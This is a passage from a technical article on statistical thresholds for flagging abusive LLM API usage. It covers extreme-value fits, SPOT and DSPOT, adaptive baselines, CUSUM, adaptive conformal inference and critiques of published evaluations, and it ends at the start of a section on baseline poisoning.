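z = u + (sigma / xi) × [(n × q / N_u)^(−xi) − 1]

If xi is 0, the threshold is u + sigma × ln(N_u / (n × q)).

The 98% quantile of the test population is 478 requests. With u at that level, N_u / n is 0.02, xi is 0.4 and sigma is 191. For a q of 0.0001, the term n × q / N_u is 0.005, and raising it to the power −0.4 gives 8.33. The threshold is therefore 478 + 478 × 7.33, or 3,981 requests, which is the correct value.

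The test population is an easy case because its tail has exactly the assumed shape. The lognormal from the traffic section, which matched the test population's 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels, is harder. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted above the lognormal's 98% quantile, with unlimited data, gives a 1-in-10,000 threshold of roughly 3,500 requests. The correct value is 3,380, and assuming a power law would give 3,981. At 1 in a million the fit is much worse, giving roughly 15,000 requests instead of 11,800. The theorem describes what happens as u rises without limit, so it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy at the level a provider chooses. Conformal p-values have a guarantee at any sample size, but they can't go below 1/(n + 1).

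### What the extrapolation costs

A provider has to estimate xi and sigma, and small errors in xi change the threshold a lot. With 10,000 accounts, about 200 exceed the 98% quantile. The standard error of the xi estimate is about (1 + xi) / √N_u, where N_u is the number of accounts above that quantile. This is about 0.1 here, so an estimate of 0.2 or 0.6 would not be very surprising. The table shows the resulting thresholds with sigma fixed at 191.

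| Estimated xi | Threshold (requests per day) | Legitimate accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential tail) | 1,492 | 0.12% |
| 0.2 | 2,281 | 0.04% |
| 0.4 (correct) | 3,981 | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 7,817 | 0.002% |

The false-alarm rate changes by a factor of more than 20 between an xi of 0.2 and an xi of 0.6. The true range is somewhat narrower because the provider estimates sigma from the same data, and samples that produce a high xi tend to produce a low sigma, so the two errors partly cancel. Allowing for this, the range within two standard errors of the correct threshold is about 2,400 to 6,800 requests.

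The next table compares the fitted threshold with the empirical quantile. Each range covers the middle 90% of results, and the ranges for the fitted threshold come from a large-sample approximation.

| Accounts in the baseline | Empirical quantile | Generalized Pareto fit above the 98% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,570 to 13,060 | about 2,600 to 6,200 |
| 100,000 | 3,320 to 5,080 | about 3,500 to 4,600 |
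| 1,000,000 | 3,740 to 4,270 | about 3,800 to 4,200 |

With 10,000 accounts, the fit removes the extremely high thresholds but hardly improves the low ones. An unlucky provider would still get almost three times as many false alarms as it wanted. With a million accounts, the gain is so small that the provider might as well read the threshold from the sorted counts and avoid the extra assumption.

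An extreme-value fit is most useful for rates too low to estimate by sorting the observed values, but its estimates are also least certain at those rates. For a target rate of 1 in 100,000 and data from 10,000 accounts, the standard error is about 46% of the threshold.

### Fitting the curve

The usual way to estimate xi and sigma is maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed excesses most probable. For excesses y₁ to y_N, where N is short for N_u, it maximizes

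−N × ln(sigma) − (1 + 1/xi) × [ln(1 + xi × y₁ / sigma) + … + ln(1 + xi × y_N / sigma)]

No formula gives xi and sigma directly, so Siffer and colleagues use a trick by the statistician Scott Grimshaw that reduces the problem to a search for the ratio xi/sigma. The equation for this ratio can have several solutions, and zero is always one of them, so a program has to find them all and compare their likelihoods. According to *Indirect Statistical Inference with Guaranteed Necessity and Sufficiency* (2025), the standard theory behind the method holds when xi is above −0.5. Power-law tails easily satisfy this, but tails with a sharp upper limit may not.

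The method of moments is simpler. It takes the mean and variance of the excesses and calculates

xi = ½ × (1 − mean² / variance)

This estimate of xi can never reach 0.5, however heavy the tail, so the method cannot describe a power law with an alpha of 2 or less. That rules it out for usage as uneven as Cursor's, which implies an xi of about 0.83. Even in the test population, the sample variance of the excesses is erratic. Maximum likelihood is therefore the better choice for usage data.

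The fit can also fail outright. In *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments*, Tonini, Vandin and colleagues (2024) tried to fit the tails of scores from several anomaly detectors on eight datasets. For four of the detectors, the software could not calculate the parameters on one to three of the datasets. A monitor that refits every night needs a fallback, such as the previous day's threshold, and should notify someone when it uses the fallback.

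### Choosing where the tail begins

Setting the level u too low biases the fit, and setting it too high makes the fit imprecise, as with x_min in the Hill estimator. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) also describes this trade-off. With 10,000 accounts, moving u from the 98% to the 99.8% quantile leaves 20 exceedances and raises the standard error of xi from 0.1 to 0.31. Moving it down to the 90% quantile gives 1,000 exceedances and a standard error of 0.04. The lower level does no harm in the test population, but at a real service the accounts around the 90% quantile may be unrelated to the shape of the tail.

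*Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) reviews the many procedures for choosing the threshold u. In one family, the analyst fits the tail at a series of levels and picks the lowest one above which the estimate of xi stays constant, apart from noise. These procedures use the fact that if the generalized Pareto distribution fits above u, it also fits above any higher level with the same xi, while sigma grows by xi times the increase in the level. Some other procedures test how well the distribution fits above each candidate level, and others extend the distribution to cover values below the tail.

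A provider can calculate the anomaly threshold with u at the 95%, 98% and 99% quantiles and compare the results. If they differ by more than the standard error explains, the tail probably doesn't have a single shape over that range.

### SPOT and DSPOT

Siffer and colleagues turned this calculation into an algorithm called SPOT (Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold), which updates the threshold as data arrive. It starts with a batch of about 1,000 values, sets u at a high quantile of the batch, fits the excesses and calculates z. It then handles each new value in one of three ways:

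1. If the value is above z, SPOT raises an alert and leaves the value out of the model.
2. If the value is between u and z, SPOT adds its excess to the stored ones, refits xi and sigma, and recalculates z.
3. If the value is at or below u, SPOT only increases its count of observations.

The program has to store only the excesses, which saves memory. The level u stays where the first batch put it.

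SPOT's initial parameter estimates are unreliable because they use so few values. If u is the 98% quantile of an initial batch of 1,000 values, SPOT has only 20 excesses from which to estimate two parameters. Collecting 1,000 daily counts from one account also takes almost three years. Hourly counts take six weeks, but q then applies to every hour. With a million accounts and a q of 0.0001, hourly checks would produce about 2,400 false alarms a day instead of 100.

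Leaving out every flagged value keeps misuse out of the model, but it also removes the largest legitimate values. The estimate of xi then falls, which lowers the threshold z and causes SPOT to discard still more values. For independent values from the test population, with u at the 98% quantile, z settles at about 2,900 requests instead of 3,981, and the false-alarm rate is about 0.022%, more than twice the target. A provider can avoid this by returning flagged values to the model once a reviewer confirms they are legitimate.

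SPOT assumes that the distribution doesn't change, so Siffer and colleagues proposed Drift SPOT (DSPOT) for data that drift. DSPOT keeps a moving average of recent unflagged values, subtracts it from each new value, and runs SPOT on the differences. It raises an alert when a value exceeds the moving average by more than z. By default, streamad, an open-source library of streaming detectors, averages the last 20 values and sets q to 0.0001.

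Subtracting an average corrects for a change in the level of usage but not in its spread. Suppose an account averages 1,000 requests a day and usually stays within 100 of that. If its business grows tenfold, its daily variation will probably grow too, perhaps to 1,000 requests, and a z learned from the old differences will be far too low. Running the algorithm on the logarithms of the counts would help, because a tenfold increase then shifts every value by the same amount.

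A sudden legitimate increase in usage causes a worse problem because DSPOT leaves flagged days out of both the moving average and the tail. If a customer launches a product and its usage jumps above the threshold, DSPOT keeps flagging it each day until usage falls or someone resets the baseline. An attacker who increases usage gradually can avoid being flagged because the threshold rises too, so a provider also needs to limit how fast the threshold can move.

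### Where usage data break the assumptions

Request counts are whole numbers, while the generalized Pareto distribution is continuous. The difference is negligible when excesses run into the hundreds, but it matters for an hourly count that rarely exceeds five, or when many accounts share one value because they run the same scheduled job. If the 98% quantile falls on such a value, far fewer than 2% of accounts may lie strictly above it. The provider should use the actual number of exceedances in the formula instead of assuming 2%, and should avoid setting u at a value that many accounts share.

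Usage caps distort the upper end of the distribution of request counts. With the cap of 3,000 requests from the previous section, about 1% of the accounts above the 98% quantile show exactly 3,000. A fit that treats those counts as exact demand gives a threshold of around 3,500, which no account can reach. Treating each capped count as "at least 3,000" in the likelihood recovers the shape of the demand. The alert still has to use attempted requests, because the capped counts never exceed 3,000.

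Mixtures of customer types are harder to deal with. Guggilam, Zaidi and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Anomaly Detection Using Extreme Value Theory*, note that extreme-value detectors typically assume a single-peaked distribution and that mixtures remain a challenge. A mixture can mislead the fit even when it has only one peak. Suppose 99% of accounts belong to individuals, whose usage follows a power law with an alpha of 4, and 1% belong to businesses with an alpha of 1.5, with both groups starting at 100 requests. If u is set at the 98% quantile, 273 requests, individuals make up 89% of the accounts above it. At the correct 1-in-10,000 threshold, 2,216 requests, businesses make up 96% of the accounts above it. The provider would estimate the shape of the tail mostly from individuals and apply it to businesses.

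Even with unlimited data, the fit in this example gives a threshold of about 1,770 requests, which produces 45% more false alarms than intended. For a target of 1 in 100,000, it gives about 4,700 requests instead of 10,000, which produces three times as many false alarms as intended. Fitting each customer type separately will correct this if the provider can tell the types apart and each has enough accounts.

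Exceedances also come in clusters, because the heaviest accounts are largely the same every day. With 200 exceedances a day, the formula gives a standard error for xi of 0.018 after a month, but the real uncertainty is much closer to 0.1, the standard error from a single day. The provider can measure this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a random sample of accounts, keeping every day of data for each, and refitting the tail each time.

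Another approach keeps only the largest value from each cluster. *A Statistical-AI Framework for Detecting Transient Flares in SDSS Stripe 82* (2026), which searches for flares in the brightness of distant galaxies' cores, keeps the largest deviation from each object's 60 to 80 observations and applies the same threshold formula to those maxima. The false-alarm rate then applies to each object rather than each observation. If a usage monitor kept only each account's busiest day of the month, its false-alarm rate would be monthly, and the provider would have to convert it before comparing it with the reviewers' daily capacity.

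### What the comparisons found

*Beyond Static Thresholds* (Nguyen, El Malki et al., 2025) compares an extreme-value threshold with the three-sigma rule for detecting signalling storms, a problem close to usage monitoring. In a signalling storm, an attacker floods a mobile-phone base station with connection requests and never completes them. The team divided four weekdays of traffic from one busy cell into 1,152 five-minute periods, then added simulated attacks to 211 periods and simulated surges of legitimate demand to 204 others. Both thresholds caught every attack and surge. Precision was 95.67% for the extreme-value threshold and 72.61% for the three-sigma rule, and the reported accuracies imply about 19 and 157 false alarms, respectively, in the 737 normal periods.

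That looks like a clear win, but several features of the design make it hard to credit to the tail model:

- The extreme-value threshold used the previous few minutes of traffic, while the three-sigma rule used an earlier weekday. The advantage may come from fresher data.
- The fit used three minutes of per-second counts with u at the 98% quantile. That is 180 values and about four exceedances, far too few to estimate the shape of a tail.
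- The operator recorded only 15-minute totals, so the team generated the per-second counts from a Poisson distribution cut off at twice its average. Such counts have no heavy tail.
- Attacks and surges filled 36% of the periods. Precision would be much lower if abnormal periods were as rare as abusive accounts.

In a separate trial with one 15-minute attack in a day, the extreme-value threshold on connection requests had a precision of 75.08%. If that figure counts seconds, as seems likely, about 300 of the day's 85,500 normal seconds (0.35%) were false alarms, more than ten times the q of 0.03% that the team had set. A second threshold, on the share of connections that devices completed, removed all the false alarms.

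Hadian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *FourStat*, compared more rules on more varied data. They applied each rule to the scores of a neural network that detects anomalies in time series, and used only series in which some threshold could separate the anomaly perfectly from normal data. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, for nine types of anomaly, and the table gives the average of the nine. Block maxima is an older extreme-value method that fits a distribution to the largest value from each block of data.

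| Rule | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 0.29 |
| Mean + 5 standard deviations | 0.42 |
| Empirical quantile | 0.29 |
| Generalized Pareto fit | 0.49 |
| Block maxima | 0.46 |

The generalized Pareto fit beat the empirical quantile on all nine types, though on one by only 0.66 to 0.65. The sigma rule also improved greatly when its multiplier rose from 3 to 5, so higher thresholds generally did better on these series, and the fit may have won partly because its threshold was stricter. It still scored far below the perfect score possible on every series.

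Tonini and colleagues compared a generalized Pareto threshold, with a q of 0.001, with a threshold at the largest score in the training data. For their own detector without smoothing, the fitted threshold raised the average detection rate from 30% to 59% and lowered precision from 100% to 90%. This advantage depended on the fitted threshold being looser than the largest training score, which is bound to be a strict threshold. A looser threshold would have caught more anomalies however the team had calculated it. On data from a paper machine, the fitted threshold flagged many brief events that the factory's experts attributed to sensor noise.

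A fair test would give every rule the same target false-alarm rate and count how often legitimate data exceed each threshold. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) comes close to this by comparing a generalized Pareto threshold with the empirical quantile at rates of 1% and 0.1%. It does not test rates below 1/n, where the empirical quantile stops working and a provider would most need the Pareto threshold.

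### Scores that credit a whole event

Point adjustment can also inflate published scores for these methods. It credits a detector that flags any single point in an anomalous stretch with detecting every point in it. Suppose anomalies fill 10% of a series in a few long stretches, and a detector flags 1% of all points at random. It will almost certainly hit each stretch at least once, so after adjustment its detection rate is 100%, its precision is 92% and its F1 is 96%. Without adjustment, its F1 is about 2%. Crediting the detector for the event is reasonable, because one alert within a long attack can be enough for a reviewer, but the adjustment counts one lucky alert as thousands of correct ones while counting each false alarm once.

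Tonini and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring individual points and reporting separately how many long events the detector found. In *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Khosravinia, Gama and Veloso (2026) used SPOT to set thresholds for a detector of faults and attacks in servers and a water-treatment plant. They report F1 scores of 95.32%, 96.19% and 83.91% on three datasets, but these results are harder to interpret. A heading in their method mentions "segment-level adjustment", but the text under it defines only the raw decision for each point, so it is unclear whether the scores include the adjustment. They also tried no other threshold rule, so the scores can't be used to tell how much SPOT contributed.

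### Testing the method on LLM usage

These studies used data from phone networks, servers and factories, not LLM traffic. In those settings a sensor or base station produces one long series, whereas an LLM provider has many accounts with short histories. It is still unclear whether extreme-value thresholds keep their target false-alarm rate on LLM usage.

The Chutes trace would allow a direct test of this extrapolation. A researcher could count each user's requests on one day, fit a tail model to the counts for a random tenth of users, and set a threshold that the model predicts will be exceeded by a share of users too small to estimate directly from that sample. The researcher could then check the prediction against the other nine-tenths. Repeating this with different random tenths would measure the extrapolation error, and checking against the next day's counts would add the effect of changes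 in usage. The trace has no labels for misuse, so some users above the threshold might be abusive, but the test would still show whether the fitted curve describes the tail.

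## Updating the baseline when normal usage changes

A threshold that is right today can be wrong next month, because normal usage changes in at least four ways. It rises and falls with the time of day and the day of the week. It shifts across the whole platform when the provider releases a new model. A single customer's usage changes when its business does. Customers also join and leave, which alters the overall distribution even if nobody behaves differently. The provider needs a separate correction for each kind of change, since a method that handles one can miss another.

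### Daily and weekly cycles

Suppose a company usually makes about 900 requests between 2 and 3 p.m. on weekdays and about 20 between 2 and 3 a.m. One night, a thief uses the company's key to make 600 requests in that same early hour. An hourly threshold of 1,000 would not flag the theft, even though 600 is 30 times the company's usual number for that hour.

The simplest correction is to divide each hour's count by the account's median for the same hour of the week over the past few weeks. Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* requires at least three weeks of history to detect a weekly cycle. The monitoring service Datadog also requires three weeks and uses up to six. With that much history, each hour of the week has only three to six earlier values, enough to estimate a typical level but far too few to estimate a tail.

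Holt-Winters forecasting makes fuller use of the history by predicting the next value as the sum of a level, a trend and a seasonal term for that point in the cycle. It then moves each of the three a little towards what happened. Brutlag, in *Aberrant Behavior Detection in Time Series for Network Monitoring*, added a separate measure of spread for each point in the cycle. This helps because forecasting may not even out the spread. When Münz and Carle, in *Application of Forecasting Techniques and Control Charts for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, forecast five-minute traffic totals from a regional internet provider, most of their forecasts removed the cycle in the average, but the errors were still larger at some times of day than at others.

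A sum of terms suits traffic whose daily swing stays the same size even when overall usage changes. But a customer that doubles its usage will probably double its afternoon peak too, so a usage monitor should multiply the terms or model the logarithm of usage.

Seasonal baselines fail when the usual schedule changes, such as on holidays or after clock changes. Münz and Carle's data dip on 3 October, a public holiday in Germany. A theft on such a day is harder to spot because the baseline is set for a busy day. Clock changes cause false alarms because a nightly job that moves from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. looks like a jump in usage at 3 a.m.

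### A launch that doubles everyone's usage

Suppose the test population's provider releases a new model and every account's usage doubles overnight. Under the population's power law, the number of accounts above any fixed high level rises by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The threshold of 3,981 requests would then flag 566 legitimate accounts per million each day, up from 100.

The provider can define the threshold as a multiple of the same day's median usage across accounts, since last week's usage predates the launch. Before the launch, the median is 132 requests and the right threshold is 3,981, so the multiple is about 30.2. The launch doubles the median to 264, which raises the threshold to 7,962 requests, and 100 accounts per million still exceed it.

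The alternative is to recompute the quantile from a rolling window of recent days. The table shows how many legitimate accounts per million each method flags.

| Full days since the launch | Fixed threshold | 30-day window | 7-day window | Multiple of the day's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 566 | 566 | 566 | 100 |
| 3 | 566 | 386 | 189 | 100 |
| 7 | 566 | 271 | 100 | 100 |
| 14 | 566 | 178 | 100 | 100 |
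| 30 | 566 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The ten reviewers can handle 200 alerts a day. Even if every alert were a false alarm, the 30-day window would overload them for 12 days and the 7-day window for 3 days.

Raising the threshold to keep false alarms constant can let misuse go undetected, because misuse doesn't necessarily double when ordinary usage does. An abusive account that makes 5,000 requests a day was above the old threshold but is well below the new one.

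Dividing by the median also fails if the launch affects only some accounts. If the heaviest tenth double their usage and the rest don't change theirs, the median stays at 132 and the monitor again flags 566 accounts per million. The widening gap among OpenAI's business customers suggests this could easily happen. Dividing by the 99% quantile would track the heavy accounts better, but misuse by 1% of accounts could then distort the baseline.

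A more specific comparison group can help. In *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis* (2008), Weston, Hand and colleagues gave each credit card account a peer group of accounts that had behaved similarly, and flagged accounts that later departed from their peers. They had to allow for fraud within the peer group, and they measured the quality of each group because the method doesn't suit every account. It probably doesn't suit the largest LLM customers, since there may be no similar customers to compare them with.

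The provider can combine the two corrections:

score = (count / account's usual count for that hour) / (median of the same ratio across the group)

A holiday that halves everyone's usage cancels out of this score, and so does a launch that doubles it.

### When one customer's business changes

If a single customer launches a successful product, its peers stay where they were and its own baseline has to move. A rolling average gives the last N days equal weight and forgets everything earlier. An exponentially weighted average forgets gradually:

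new baseline = λ × today's count + (1 − λ) × old baseline

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. A count from j days ago has a weight of λ(1 − λ)^j, so with a λ of 0.1 each day's count gets 10% less weight than the next day's. If daily counts are independent, this average is as precise as a plain average over (2 − λ) / λ days. This number of days, the effective memory, is 9 for a λ of 0.2, 19 for 0.1 and 39 for 0.05.

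Suppose the customer goes from 1,000 requests a day to 10,000, and the monitor flags any day above three times the baseline. If the baseline is a weighted average with a 30-day memory (a λ of 0.065), the monitor raises alerts for five days before the baseline catches up. A plain 30-day average takes eight days and a 30-day median takes 15, because the median doesn't move until the new level fills half the window.

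But a thief who makes 10,000 requests a day with a stolen key also stops raising alerts after five days. Request counts alone aren't enough to tell theft from growth, so a reviewer needs to determine the cause before the baseline absorbs the increase. If the growth is legitimate, the reviewer can reset the baseline at once. Otherwise, the provider should remove the days with the increased traffic from the baseline.

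A second signal can speed this up. Yoachimik's *Introducing Cloudflare Adaptive DDoS Protection* describes a system against flood attacks that also scores how likely traffic is to be automated, which helps it tell a surge of real visitors from an attack. That score would be of little use to an LLM provider, because its legitimate heavy users are mostly automated. Most of the system's rules at first only log the traffic they would have blocked, and a provider could test a new baseline the same way.

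### A changing mix of customers

In the mixture from the extreme-value section, 99% of accounts are individuals with an alpha of 4 and 1% are businesses with an alpha of 1.5. A threshold of 2,216 requests flags 100 accounts per million. If the share of businesses grows to 2%, the same threshold flags 196 per million, although no customer has changed its behaviour. The overall median rises by less than one request, so dividing by the median wouldn't correct for the change.

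Separate baselines solve this problem. The threshold that 1 account in 10,000 exceeds is 1,000 requests for individuals and about 46,400 for businesses, and neither depends on how many accounts of each type there are. Separate baselines also lower the threshold for individuals, which was previously 2,216 requests.

But a business account can now make 46,000 requests without triggering an alert, and an account whose owner has moved from a hobby project to a company may still be in the wrong group. Small groups have too few accounts to estimate a quantile reliably. Grouping accounts by their current usage is especially risky, because an account that turns abusive may move into a group where heavy usage is normal.

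### How long the window should be

A longer window contains more large values, but it follows changes more slowly, and some of those values come from a time when usage was different.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic threshold rule* uses a relatively short baseline, comparing the last five minutes of network traffic with the mean and standard deviation of the last four hours. This baseline adapts to the daily cycle, but not perfectly, since traffic that climbs steadily for four hours ends up 1.7 standard deviations above its own mean. Microsoft calculates its bounds from the last 10 days and warns that slow changes will probably not trigger an alert. Cloudflare's protection against flood attacks rebuilds its profiles daily from the past seven days and discards the top 5% of rates as outliers, but a usage monitor needs the data in that tail.

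For conformal p-values, one bound covers both sides of the trade-off. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, give each past observation a weight w between 0 and 1, with a total of W. The false-alarm rate can exceed its target by at most

(w₁ × d₁ + … + wₙ × dₙ) / (W + 1)

where each d measures how far that observation is from being interchangeable with today's, from 0 for fully interchangeable to 1. Giving old observations less weight reduces this error. It also reduces W, and no p-value can be smaller than 1 / (W + 1).

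If the weights on one account's daily counts fall by 10% a day, the total weight W is at most 10, so the false-alarm rate cannot go below 9%. A rate of 1 in 10,000 needs a W of 9,999, which takes over a year of hourly counts at full weight. Martinez Gil and colleagues learn the weights from the data, subject to a minimum W. Their method can give more weight to earlier points in a cycle that resemble the present, rather than just favouring the latest ones.

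Other methods avoid a single window length. *Segmented Confidence Sequences and Multi-Scale Adaptive Confidence Segments for Anomaly Detection* (Li and Gautam, 2025) describes how to adapt the threshold to local segments of a series. Li and Gautam report much better F1 scores than rolling quantiles on chip-manufacturing data, but F1 scores don't measure how well either method kept to a target false-alarm rate.

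For LLM usage, it seems best to estimate the level and the tail over different periods. One day of data is enough to estimate the level, because the relative standard error of the median in the test population is 1 / (alpha × √n), or about 1.3% even for a group of 1,000 accounts. The provider can estimate the multiple of 30.2 from several months of data by dividing each day's counts by that day's median. This works as long as the tail keeps its shape relative to the median, so the provider has to keep checking that it does.

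### Borrowing a baseline for new accounts

Microsoft's alerts stay silent for a new resource until there is enough data, which would leave a newly opened abusive account unwatched. Shrinkage instead starts from the peer group and gives the account's own history more weight as it grows:

baseline = (n × own average + c × group average) / (n + c)

Here n is the number of days of history, and both averages use the logarithms of daily counts. The constant c is the day-to-day variance of one account's log counts divided by the variance of typical levels between accounts. If the accounts in the group are similar, c is large and the group average influences the baseline for longer.

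Suppose c is 2, the group's typical level is 100 requests a day, and a new account makes 1,000 every day. Its baseline starts at 100 and reaches about 215 after one day, 518 after five and 811 after 20. The baseline is uncertain at first, so the margin above it should be wider. On the logarithmic scale, the margin should use the day-to-day standard deviation multiplied by √(1 + 1/(n + c)), which makes it 22% larger on the first day and 2% larger after 20 days.

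An exponentially weighted average that starts at the group's level works similarly to shrinkage. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* shows that the starting value keeps a weight of (1 − λ)^n, which is 35% after ten days when λ is 0.1. Shrinkage with a c of 2 would reduce the group's weight to 17% in the same time. Starting from the account's own first day is riskier because one odd day could distort the baseline for weeks. Brutlag calculates that with a daily cycle and the same constant, the initial value still has a weight of 39% after ten days.

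The formula is the best possible estimate if the logarithms are normally distributed and the days are independent, but neither is quite true of usage. Busy days tend to follow busy days, so ten days of data contain less information than ten independent days would. Because the tail is heavy, some new accounts really are enormous, and shrinkage will make a large company's first week look suspicious unless the provider puts the company in the right group.

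### Detecting small, lasting rises

An account that normally makes 1,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 100, might rise to 1,100 and stay there. A three-sigma threshold of 1,300 will rarely notice. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses until they amount to something:

1. Express the day's count as a z-score, using a baseline from before any suspected change.
2. Subtract an allowance, usually half the rise that the monitor should detect. For a rise of one standard deviation this is 0.5.
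3. Add the result to the running sum, and set the sum to 0 if it would go negative.
4. Raise an alert if the sum exceeds a limit, often 5.

On normal days the allowance pulls the sum back towards 0. After a rise of one standard deviation, the sum grows by 0.5 a day on average. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, where the mean rises to about 56.5 after the seventh value. None of the later values reaches the three-sigma limit of 65. The running sum goes from 0.14 to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, so it raises an alert on the fifth value after the change.

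The same textbook gives the average number of observations before an alert, for normal data and versions of both rules that also watch for falls:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Three-sigma rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM is much faster for small shifts and slightly slower for large ones, so a provider could run both.

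A version that detects only rises would raise a false alarm about every 930 days per account, which is still more than 1,000 a day across a million accounts. Raising the limit from 5 to about 7.4 would cut that to 100 a day, but a rise of one standard deviation would then take about 15 days to detect instead of 10. The added delay is modest because detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, as Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) distinguishes this average time from the chance of a false alarm within a set period. Even at an average of one false alarm per 10,000 days, each legitimate account has about a 3.6% chance of one within a year.

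These figures depend on the data being normally distributed. If an account's daily counts followed the test population's distribution instead, a single day of 987 requests would raise the sum from 0 to above 5, which would happen about one day in 300.

CUSUM also works badly with a baseline that adapts. Suppose usage rises by one standard deviation and the baseline is an exponentially weighted average with a λ of 0.1. After a week, the baseline has absorbed more than half the rise, and the remainder is smaller than the allowance. The expected excesses over the allowance add up to 1.7, far below the limit of 5.

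A fixed baseline, by contrast, can cause false alarms when normal usage changes. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) reports that CUSUM had a false-positive rate above 95% when tested on reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error. The agents controlled simulated robots while a second model predicted what each agent would observe next, and CUSUM monitored the prediction errors. Hong attributes the false alarms to CUSUM's assumption of steady noise, since the prediction model was imperfect and the distribution of its errors kept changing.

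The length of the tests may also have contributed. Each ran for 1,000 steps, with the first 300 used as a baseline. If the 95% is the share of tests with at least one alarm, a textbook CUSUM that detects only increases would raise an alarm in about half the tests even on steady normal data. Hong doesn't give the CUSUM's settings, so it is hard to tell how much of the rate came from the changing signal.

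Münz and Carle recommend the usual remedy for a changing signal, which is to forecast it and monitor the forecast errors. Hong's signal already consisted of forecast errors, so the remedy works only if the errors are stable. Münz and Carle got good results from a plain threshold on the errors of a simple exponentially weighted forecast. For usage that changes often, this is probably a better starting point than CUSUM.

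### Adaptive conformal inference

A provider can correct the threshold whenever it produces too many or too few alerts, without modelling how usage changes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) does this by adjusting a working false-alarm rate r, which starts at the target rate f, using a step size g.

1. Set the threshold at the level that a share r of recent values exceeded.
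2. Record an error of 1 if the new value exceeds the threshold, and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Update the working rate: new r = old r + g × (f − error).
4. Repeat with the next value.

Each alert lowers r, which raises the threshold, and each value without an alert raises r slightly. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, an alert lowers r by 0.0045 and a value without an alert raises it by 0.0005, so it takes nine values without an alert to cancel one alert.

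Gibbs and Candès used those settings to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks. The adaptive method stayed close to its target for all of them, but a version with a fixed rate clearly failed on some, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

The method has a guarantee that holds however the data change. After T steps, the share of errors differs from the target by at most

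(max(r₁, 1 − r₁) + g) / (T × g)

where r₁ is the starting rate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual conformal one, because it covers only the average over the whole stream. A monitor could satisfy it by alternating between silence and floods of alerts.

The guarantee takes a very long time to become useful when the target is strict. With a target of 0.01% and a step size of 0.005, the bound shrinks to the size of the target only after about 2 million steps. A single alert also lowers the working rate r by almost 0.005, which is 50 times the target. This makes r negative and the threshold infinite, so the monitor raises no alerts for the next 9,800 observations, or 27 years for one account with daily counts.

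A provider can avoid this by updating one shared threshold each day, using the share of all accounts flagged instead of the 0 or 1. In the launch example, with calibration data from before the launch, the excess of alerts is then multiplied by 1 − 5.66 × g each day, where g is the step size. A step size of 0.005 removes only 2.8% of the excess a day, but a step size of 0.1 removes 57% and reduces the count from 566 to 138 within three days.

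The update counts every alert as a false alarm, even correct ones, so a surge in real misuse raises the threshold. That may be acceptable if the provider mainly wants to keep the queue at 200 alerts a day. If it wants a fixed false-alarm rate, it should count only alerts where reviewers found the usage legitimate, which delays each update until they have decided.

### Limiting how fast the threshold moves

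Every method that updates a threshold can overreact to one unusual day, and an attacker can exploit the updates. A provider can limit both risks by restricting how far the threshold moves in each update.

In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) gradually updated their anomaly thresholds for measurements from two European Space Agency missions. Every month, they retrained their detectors on the previous month's data and fitted a generalized Pareto tail to the anomaly scores. They set the new threshold to 5% of the fitted value plus 95% of the old threshold, and limited the change to 5% per month.

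With these settings, the smoothing limits changes to the threshold much more than the cap does. Each update moves the threshold 5% of the way to the fitted value, so it can never lower the threshold by more than 5%, and can raise it by more than 5% only if the fitted value is more than twice the old threshold. The cap therefore guards only against extremely high estimates.

| Result | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
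|---|---|---|
| Precision (events) | 85.2% | 72.1% |
| Detection rate (events) | 40.8% | 62.1% |
| F0.5, which favours precision over detection | 0.700 | 0.698 |
| Normal data points flagged | 2.3% | 19.9% |

An earlier unsupervised system had F0.5 scores of 0.424 and 0.882, so the new method did better on the first mission and worse on the second, though the earlier tests used a fixed split of the data. As the last row shows, the detector flagged about 20% of normal points on the second mission, although the target was for 1% of scores to exceed the threshold. Some of those may come from merging alerts less than six hours apart into one event. Alcarria and colleagues note that their target is not a guaranteed false-positive rate. They didn't test the same detectors without the smoothing and the cap, so we can't tell from the results whether either one helped.

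Monthly steps of this size would be much too slow for an LLM provider. After the launch that doubles everyone's usage, the threshold would start at 3,981 requests and reach only about 5,800 after a year. The monitor would then still flag 220 legitimate accounts per million each day. Taking the same steps daily would close half the gap in two weeks and 90% of it in about 45 days. If the provider first divides usage by the day's median, the threshold doesn't have to adjust to the launch, and tightly limiting how fast it moves does much less harm.

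## How deliberate traffic can shift a baseline, and what limits it

When a monitor's baseline follows recent traffic, a person who plans to misuse the service can send extra traffic beforehand so that the monitor will treat heavy usage as normal. This is called poisoning, and it doesn't require access to the provider's records, because the monitor collects the extra traffic along with everyone else's.

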